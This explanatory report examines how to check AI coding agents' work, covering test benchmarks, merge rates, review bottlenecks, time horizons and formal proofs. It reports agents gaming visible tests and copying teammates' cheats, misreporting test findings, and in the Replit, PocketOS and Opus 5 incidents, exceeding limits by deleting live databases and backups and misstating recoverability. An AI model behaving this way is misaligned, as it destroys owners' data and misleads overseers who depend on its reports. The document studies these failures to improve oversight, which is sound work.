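The agents should also not share their working records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated without seeing another agent cheat. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. A team that catches a cheat should therefore reject the work and remove the cheat from the record that other agents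 read.

An agent that works alone can still record the result it expects before it sees the actual one. Cognition has its agent Devin test finished changes by clicking through the program like a user. Pesok (2026), in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, reports that Devin misreports its findings less often if, just before each step, it writes down what should happen. An unexpected result is then harder to explain away. Pesok gives no figures, and says models still sometimes trigger a result with code instead of using the buttons as a customer would.

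Measuring the strength of a test suite before and after a change can expose tests that an agent has weakened. This matters most when the agent is changing the tests themselves. Airbnb used AI to move nearly 3,500 test files to a new testing framework in six weeks, which the company had expected to take a year and a half by hand. An agent could have made any of those files pass by deleting the assertions in it. tianpan.co's *The Ten-Thousand-File Codemod* recommends comparing the number of assertions and the coverage before and after such a migration. Comparing mutation scores would be slower but stricter, because a test can keep the same number of assertions and the same coverage while checking much less.

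Even a strong test suite can contain wrong expected values, so somebody who knows the requirement has to check them. This is often much easier than reading code. An agent can present the cinema's tests as a short list of ages and prices, and the manager can see at once that a customer of 65 should get the discount. If the agent writes the tests from the cinema's price list before it opens the code, the manager may also discover that the program has been overcharging some customers.

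## How reliable are agents on small tickets?

A good ticket for a small bug specifies the result the agent should produce, just as the cinema's price list specifies the correct results for the cinema's tests.

### One ticket written two ways

A ticket is small and checkable when someone can reproduce the fault, the developer knows roughly where it is in the code, and a test can confirm the fix by failing before the change and passing after it.

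Suppose a company's program exports its customer list as a text file, with commas between the columns. One customer, "Reed, Shaw and Co", has a comma in its name, so a spreadsheet puts "Shaw and Co" in the next column, where the address should be. A developer could write the ticket in either of these ways:

- Vague: "The customer export is broken for some accounts. Please fix it."
- Checkable: "When we export the customer 'Reed, Shaw and Co', half the name ends up in the address column. The whole name should be in the first column, exactly as typed. The code that writes the file is in export.py. Add a test with this customer that fails now and passes after the fix."

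An agent given the vague ticket might repair a different fault in the export, such as garbled accents. It might leave out any customer whose record causes trouble, producing a file that looks tidy but is incomplete. It might also separate the columns with semicolons, which would fix the fault but break the accounting program that reads the file every night. The existing tests could pass in all three cases.

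The test in the checkable ticket would catch the first two mistakes, and also the third if it reads the file the way the accounting program does. The words "exactly as typed" help because without them an agent could line up the columns by deleting the comma from the name. The agent could still mishandle names that contain quotation marks, or overlook a second export with the same fault.

Naming the file also makes supervision easier, since a team can automatically send any change outside export.py to a person for review. But the developer may be wrong about where the fault is. In 1Password's study of security patches, wrong guidance roughly halved the share of clean fixes.

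### How tickets became a benchmark

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned tickets like this into *SWE-bench*, which became a standard test of coding agents. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

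An agent receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the project as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests. Its change has to pass the tests that came with the human fix, plus a median of 51 others that check for regressions. The human fixes changed an average of 33 lines in projects of about 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to make the change is a large part of the work.

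In 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified, leaving out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of those 500, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are near the maximum.

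The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because in three years agents went from almost never passing the tests for a small bug to nearly always passing them. Differences between leading agents meant little even before agents reached that level. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found 285 tasks that all of the top ten entries on the official leaderboard had solved and 51 that none of them had.

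### When the test and the ticket don't match

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%.

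In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One ticket asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would include type information. The maintainers' fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and their tests imported it by name. The ticket didn't mention that name, so an agent could solve the problem correctly and still fail the tests.

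In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task described only one.

An agent can pass tests like these only by guessing well or by remembering the original fix from its training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some fixes or task descriptions. On a task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2's reasoning included an option added in a later version of the framework. The tests required that option, but the ticket didn't ask for it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

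Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. Memory probably explains many of those passes, though some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers believed, because an agent can sometimes infer a name from nearby code.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The leading score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

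Some faulty tests were too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this problem more often than any other.

Benchmark designers took these tests from developers who had written each one for a specific fix and could settle anything unclear by talking to each other. A company that writes its own tickets can avoid much of this problem by stating in each ticket every name and behaviour the test requires.

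### Would maintainers merge the fix?

Even a fair test checks only part of what maintainers care about. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

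The 296 pull requests covered 95 issues and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests had rejected good work.

The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

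After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Of every 100 attempts, about 56 passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 21 of those, or 31 to 32 after the adjustment.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

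- the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions;
- the change broke other code;
- the change didn't properly fix the issue.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the issue. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models.

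Some of the passing fixes that weren't mergeable did work but would have made the project harder to maintain, so the study doesn't show that half of the passing fixes were wrong. Maintainability matters less to a company that plans to replace the program next year. Strictness about final details doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When METR counted any change that was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were still about half their automatic scores.

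The adjustment is also approximate, because it assumes that the maintainers would reject good agent work about as often as they rejected human work that their projects had already merged. They may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. However, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

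The maintainers found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a good change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and came from three projects. An unfair test also doesn't affect the result when the change is bad for another reason.

The newest model in METR's study is more than a year old. Newer evidence comes from Senior SWE-Bench, a set of harder tasks from the AI data company Snorkel. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, but only 34.7% of its attempts also met the standard for code quality. So about 44% of its working solutions fell short on quality. AI models did the judging, so this isn't directly comparable with METR's result, but it suggests that the gap between passing tests and writing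 acceptable code hasn't closed.

### One ticket after another

Benchmarks usually start each task from code that people wrote and checked. But when a team gives an agent ticket after ticket, the agent's later changes build on its earlier ones.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request involved roughly 400 changed lines, more than most small tickets. Ten models worked through the chains. After each request, hidden tests checked whether the code was right, but the agent moved on to the next request without being told the result.

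When the agents worked on code that had passed its checks, they completed about 95% of requests but only 51% of the 20-request chains. This is largely because each chain has 20 chances to fail. If each request succeeds 95% of the time, all 20 will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The measured share of chains with no misses or regressions was close to that, at 39%. The completion rate was higher because agents repaired some mistakes before the end of the chain.

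An undetected fault in earlier code also made an agent about twice as likely to fail a request that built on it. Agents did nearly as well when building on their own checked code as on the developers' code.

The agents couldn't supply the missing check themselves. Their own tests barely reduced the chance of a miss, and when the models reviewed finished work, they judged it correctly only 53% of the time. Even minimal outside feedback helped. Sending "verification failed" after each failed request and allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains to 59%. Agents repaired more mistakes when they also learned which test had failed.

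AI models wrote the descriptions of the requests, so unclear instructions may have caused some failures. The result still supports checking each ticket before starting another that depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta found that a mistake no longer harmed the next request once an agent had repaired it. False alarms that rejected one correct result in ten reduced the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points.

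### How agents' public pull requests fare

Public merge rates cover much more work than any benchmark, though they measure something different. Amplifying found that projects merged 60.3% of 63,599 Devin pull requests between 22 June and 16 August 2026. It later found that they merged 70.4% of 83,590 between 24 August and 18 October. The 2025 figure from Cognition, which makes Devin, was 67%.

A ten-point rise in two months may have little to do with the agent. The number of people behind Amplifying's samples of about 12,600 recent pull requests fell from 1,756 to 1,220, so the habits of a few heavy users could have influenced the later figure more.

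Merge rates also depend on the type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents, using data up to July 2025. Each pull request had at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator.

| Type of task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Setting up automated checks | 75.0% |
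| Build tools | 72.5% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* found a similar pattern, in which documentation and build changes were accepted more often than features and fixes.

Merge rates don't simply reflect how easy work is to check. Bug fixes had no higher a merge rate than new features, even though a test can show that a fault is gone. Documentation had one of the highest rates, but no test can establish that an explanation is clear. Pinna and colleagues suggest that maintainers may review documentation less strictly, which seems likely, since a clumsy sentence does less harm than a faulty payment.

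Merge rates for bug fixes also varied widely between agents. Maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 45.6% of Devin's, but the agents worked in different projects, so this isn't a fair comparison.

Smaller changes seem to fare better. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which maintainers were less likely to merge larger agent pull requests. In one study, this held for every agent.

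### Why a merge is weak evidence

Projects merge many changes without any visible review. In Amplifying's autumn figures, 86.9% of Devin's merged pull requests had no review on record, and the median time to merge was 23 minutes. Some owners may have tested the code on their own computers, which would leave no trace on GitHub. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a 19-line performance fix by Codex. The project's owner opened the pull request and merged it four minutes later, without a review or comment. Small projects merged 64% of performance fixes, and large ones merged 44%.

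A rejected pull request is also weak evidence that the agent failed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. Of the merged ones, 15.4% needed a reviewer's comments or corrections first. A merge rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the work was right or that 30% was wrong.

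Agents' work gets merged less often than people's, at least in older data. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code were merged, compared with 91.0% of human ones, and attributes most of the rejections to circumstances in the project rather than faults in the code.

What happens to code after a merge is better evidence of its quality. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days of a merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Overall, agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate, though the true difference could plausibly be from 5% to 112%.

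Both percentages are low, but they count only bugs that someone found and fixed. Some of the code in the human group probably came from AI tools that left no signature, so the real gap may be larger.

Agents' code also needed more maintenance relative to human code in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. The ratio of the two maintenance rates was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points. This doesn't prove that review prevented the problems, because projects that review more may be more careful in other ways.

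### More work in each day's merges

Developers also merge work larger than small tickets. Epoch AI examined the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, where 41 core contributors work on the agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each contributor on each working day.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth rose from 14.9% to 25.1%. These figures measure output per day, so the increases may come from more pull requests as well as larger ones.

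The 2.0% starting point is shaky because it represents only two of 101 working days, and the share was lower in the following two quarters. The time estimates are also rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the totals as an upper limit on time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

Even so, the increase since late 2025 is large enough to add noticeably to the work of reviewing.

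## Which software work should stay with people, and is that changing?

A company that can't review every change has to decide which tasks most need a person. It might assign a task to a person because nobody has settled what the software should do, because there is no easy way to check the result, or because a mistake couldn't be undone. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and better models help more with some than with others.

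### When nobody has decided what the software should do

A public library that wants popular books to reach more readers could shorten loans, limit reservations or fine people for late returns. An agent could write and test the software for any of these in an afternoon. But fines might keep poorer readers away. The library's managers have to decide how much that matters, because a test can only show whether the software does what somebody has already decided it should do.

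Cognition admits that Devin can't complete an ambiguous project using its own judgement. A more capable agent might ask better questions, or build all three versions so that the managers could try them. Building three versions used to be too much work for most teams, so agents may well improve these decisions even if people still make them.

Some requirements are missing because nobody thought of them. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that an AI reviewer examines the existing code and rarely points out a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the library's new page shows everyone in the queue the borrower's name, it could pass every test because no test checks privacy, but a librarian would probably object at once.

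### When every good check is expensive

A program's architecture is the way its developers divide it into parts. An online shop might have separate programs for stock, payments and delivery, so that three teams can work independently. The developers find out whether that division was wise over years of changing the software. Building the shop both ways and maintaining both versions for three years could settle the question sooner, but it would cost the company far more than the decision is worth.

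Maintainability is also hard to test, and project maintainers rejected many agent fixes that had passed every test. Some performance and security properties are hard to check too. A team can time how fast a page loads today, but to predict how fast it will load on the busiest shopping day of the year, they have to guess what customers will do. They can also test whether a particular attack fails, but they can't test every possible attack.

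The value of a check depends on the program. Osmani suggests considering what happens if the code breaks, how long it will last and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that will be discarded next month doesn't need a sound architecture, so an agent can design it unsupervised even though nobody can easily check the design.

### When a mistake is permanent

Sometimes the requirement is clear and the check is reliable, but it comes too late to prevent harm. For example, someone can quickly confirm that an agent deleted the wrong customer records, but only after the records are gone.

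In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent from changing the data.

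The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog. An agent's account of the damage is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company can recover.

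A routine task can become dangerous because of what the agent can access. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident at a startup called PocketOS. The agent found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the data and the backups. A company that sorts tasks only by what it asks the agent to do would have missed this danger.

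Strong coding skills don't rule out such mistakes. Claude Opus 5 performed best on both strict migration benchmarks. Yet Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 it mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. The count gives no failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely, but it suggests that these incidents are more than a few isolated accidents.

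A person has to approve a dangerous command before an agent runs it. Watching the agent work gives little protection, because it can delete a database in nine seconds. Reviewing pull requests doesn't help either, because the agent can run commands long before it opens one.

### The same error rate at two different prices

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, and each task it takes over saves £50 of an engineer's time. A mistake on a web page costs only £200, because somebody notices it within the hour and restores the old page, but a mistake in the customer database destroys records and costs £500,000.

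| For every 100 tasks | Web page | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time saved | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Expected number of mistakes | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of mistakes | £400 | £1,000,000 |
| Error rate at which the company breaks even | 25% | 0.01% |

The agent is worth using for web pages but far too risky for the database. The averages understate the danger to a small company, which might not survive a single £500,000 loss.

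Few companies alter their live database often enough to tell whether an agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 database tasks, a rate that would solve the problem in theory. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a company would need to see about 30,000 such tasks without a mistake.

It is usually easier to reduce the cost of mistakes. If a backup cuts the cost of a mistake to £1,000, the company breaks even at an error rate of 5%, so a rate of 2% is acceptable. The backup has to be very reliable, though. If it fails one time in 100, the average cost of a mistake rises to about £6,000 and the break-even rate falls to 0.8%. If it fails one time in 1,000, the break-even rate is 3.3%. A company can learn a lot about how reliable its backups are by practising a full recovery. It should also keep them where the agent can't reach them, or one mistake could destroy both the data and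 the backups, as happened at PocketOS.

Companies can make other tasks reversible. An agent can try a change on a copy of the database, or mark records as deleted 30 days before they are erased. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a million emails or leaking a list of passwords.

### What review catches and what it costs

A human reviewer can question whether a change is a good idea, notice that it exposes readers' names, or object to a design that will be awkward to extend. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, so more than one person can repair it later.

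Osmani argues that review used to keep pace only because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Their changes can also be harder to read than a colleague's, because a colleague can explain her intent, while an agent's reasoning usually isn't saved with the code. One developer he quotes described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani recommends that every agent's pull request state its purpose, list the options the agent rejected and include the test results, so the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct them.

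AI tools can do some of the code review. Osmani reports that Anthropic's review tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. The tool therefore raises few false alarms, but the 1% figure doesn't measure how many faults it misses.

Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code, 93.4% of which were flagged by only one reviewer. Osmani takes this as a reason to use two reviewers of different kinds, which seems sensible. Some of those places may have been false alarms, but if most were real faults, each reviewer missed most of the faults the others found.

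### When agents outpace reviewers

Suppose a team can review 40 pull requests a day and its agents open 44. After 50 working days, 200 pull requests are waiting, which would take five days to review, and the queue is still growing. The team can slow the agents down, find a faster way to check their work, or merge some of it unread.

In *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, looked for signs of this in two years of records on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. The analysis, which dates from March, compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. An incident is a failure in software that people are using, such as an outage.

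| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

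Reviewers seem to have become a bottleneck. The 31.3% increase in unreviewed pull requests is relative, so if 10% of a team's pull requests went unreviewed before, about 13% would now. Osmani finds this result the hardest to dismiss because nobody chose to stop reviewing.

The results are correlational, so AI may not have caused all the changes. Teams generally used AI most in the later quarters, when their products, staff and workload may also have been different. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own, so the figures mostly describe people working with AI tools, and unsupervised agents could do better or worse.

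The most alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, also doesn't fit the others. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but merges per developer went up. Faros may have calculated the two incident figures from different groups of companies. If the number of developers stayed the same, the other figures imply that incidents per pull request rose by about 36%. Because the average pull request also grew by 51%, incidents per changed line may not have risen. Faros says it plans to examine the effect of pull request size.

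Faros found the same deterioration in companies with strong engineering practices, whereas a 2025 survey by the research group DORA had concluded that such practices offer some protection. Velosa cites evidence that AI can speed up review. In a year-long study of 300 engineers at a large technology company, review cycles became 31.8% shorter.

Faros argues that an agent's work should have to pass tests and scanners before a person sees it, and that hiring more reviewers doesn't fix the underlying problem. Both Faros and Osmani recommend deciding in advance how much review each part of a program needs. In Osmani's version, a settings change gets an automatic check and a glance, while a payments change gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security review and a person who owns that system. This won't make the reviewers faster, but the team will know which changes it is merging unread.

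### How far have the models moved?

METR's latest measurements suggest that agents are improving quickly. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same ones. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

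*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

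An agent with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so a company can't leave it alone for 27 hours and trust the result. If the company can't check the work, it may want a 99% success rate. Suppose that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one fifth as long, or about five and a half hours. On the kind of curve METR uses, its success rate would reach 99% only for tasks of about eight minutes. Extending the curve that far is speculative, but it shows why a model can be very useful and still need its work checked.

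The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

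Progress on work that is hard to score matters more for deciding what people should keep. Kinniment and colleagues found gains there too. One task was to design a new test of AI abilities, which METR's researchers then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year ago as "clearly below" it. However, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

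Both tasks need the kind of judgement a software architect uses, though neither is software design. The results suggest that agents are getting better at such work, but from a much lower starting point. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI has found that recent progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

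Ordinary work inside companies also seems harder for AI than benchmark tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

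Naam's comparison is a good argument against applying benchmark horizons directly to a company's work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. An employee's request often depends on facts that nobody wrote down, and the employee may reject a result that would pass a test. Companies keep some tasks with people for these same reasons.

### Will better models need fewer checks?

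Programmers already trust compilers to turn their code into millions of instructions for the processor. Almost nobody checks these instructions by hand, because experience has shown that compilers make far fewer mistakes than people do. Programmers might eventually trust agents in the same way.

A check also becomes less useful as mistakes get rarer. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and gets 999 right, and a check wrongly rejects 1% of good work. The check would reject about ten good results and stop at most one bad one. The company might do better to accept everything and inspect a sample. If it examined 300 randomly chosen changes and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

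This is a strong case for routine, reversible work. But the company can only measure the error rate if someone can recognise an error, and errors in architecture are hard to recognise. The company also learns little about how the agent would handle payments from a sample of web page changes. And 300 good results are weak evidence against a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks, which may be too often if the mistake destroys a database.

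Agents are also less predictable than compilers. A compiler treats the same code the same way each time, so when someone finds and fixes a fault, everyone benefits. An agent may handle the same request differently the next time, and existing tests tend to be worse at catching the mistakes stronger models make. Better models will probably reduce the need to check each change before they remove the need for checking altogether.

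### Can new checks bring in more work?

Another view is that companies will hand more tasks to agents as they find better ways to check the results. AAIF reports that one company, HumanLayer, argues that a software "dark factory", which runs without people, will be impossible until agents have much better verifiers.

The most powerful check is a machine-checked proof. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An agent writes the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

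Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every possible input, including all 18 billion billion pairs for a function that adds two 32-bit numbers. Nobody has to trust the agent or understand its reasoning, because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it.

Until recently, proving ordinary software correct took too much work. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but its original proof took roughly 20 person-years. Agents could greatly reduce this work. They can use a proof checker to see immediately whether an attempt has worked, and this kind of feedback also makes it easy to train models on the task.

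A proof could be especially useful in a migration. The specification could require each new function to return the same result as the old one for every possible input, so nobody would have to write down all the old program's rules. The new program would have the old one's bugs, but the company could fix them later.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet that requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order, but it would be useless. The team also has to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input.

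Mistakes in business rules are harder to spot. If the specification for a shop's free delivery says "more than £50" instead of "£50 or more", an agent can prove that the program matches the specification in every case, even though the program wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50.

Experts can leave gaps too. Most Wi-Fi networks once relied on a security protocol called WPA2, and researchers had proved that its method of agreeing on a key kept the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which weakened the encryption enough to expose some traffic. The proof was still correct, but it didn't require a device to install each key only once.

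A team can test a specification much as it would test a test suite, by writing deliberately wrong programs and checking whether the specification rules them out. In the sorting example, a program that returns an empty list would have exposed the fault. People who know the requirement should also read the specification. A specification for sorting is much shorter than the program, but one for an insurance premium with forty rules might be nearly as long as the code.

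Proofs also rest on assumptions, such as that the processor works correctly and that an outside payment service behaves as documented. And nobody has a formal definition of code that is pleasant to maintain, or of a fair way to lend library books. Proofs are therefore likely to let agents take on more work where people can state exactly what they want, including some security properties that tests can't establish, while leaving most product and design choices with people.

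### Does someone always have to answer for a change?

Some people would require human approval however reliable agents become. If a faulty change stops a thousand people's wages, somebody has to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps lose their job over it. Osmani lists accountability among the things that can't transfer to a model, because "you cannot page a model at 3am". The people who lost their wages are also entitled to more than an average error rate, and can reasonably ask who decided the change was safe and why.

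Accountability also affects how carefully people work. An engineer who will have to repair a system at night has good reason to ask awkward questions before a change goes live. If no person is responsible for the decision, those questions may not get asked.

These are good reasons for a named person to be responsible for each important system, and they still apply as models improve. That person can be responsible without reading every line. The head of maintenance at an airline, for example, is responsible for repairs that other people carry out, and decides who is qualified, which inspections each repair needs and when an aircraft must stay on the ground.

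Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who runs 20 to 30 agents at once, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, uses an automated check before each merge and steps in when an agent gets stuck. But he works alone and has no old system to maintain, and Osmani warns that the same habits could cause serious trouble in a company with many users.

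Approval can also become a formality. If an engineer has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She will take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of catching, and customers will learn very little from her approval about whether anyone considered the risk. She could do more good by choosing the checks, reading a random sample of the changes and personally approving the few commands that nobody could undo.
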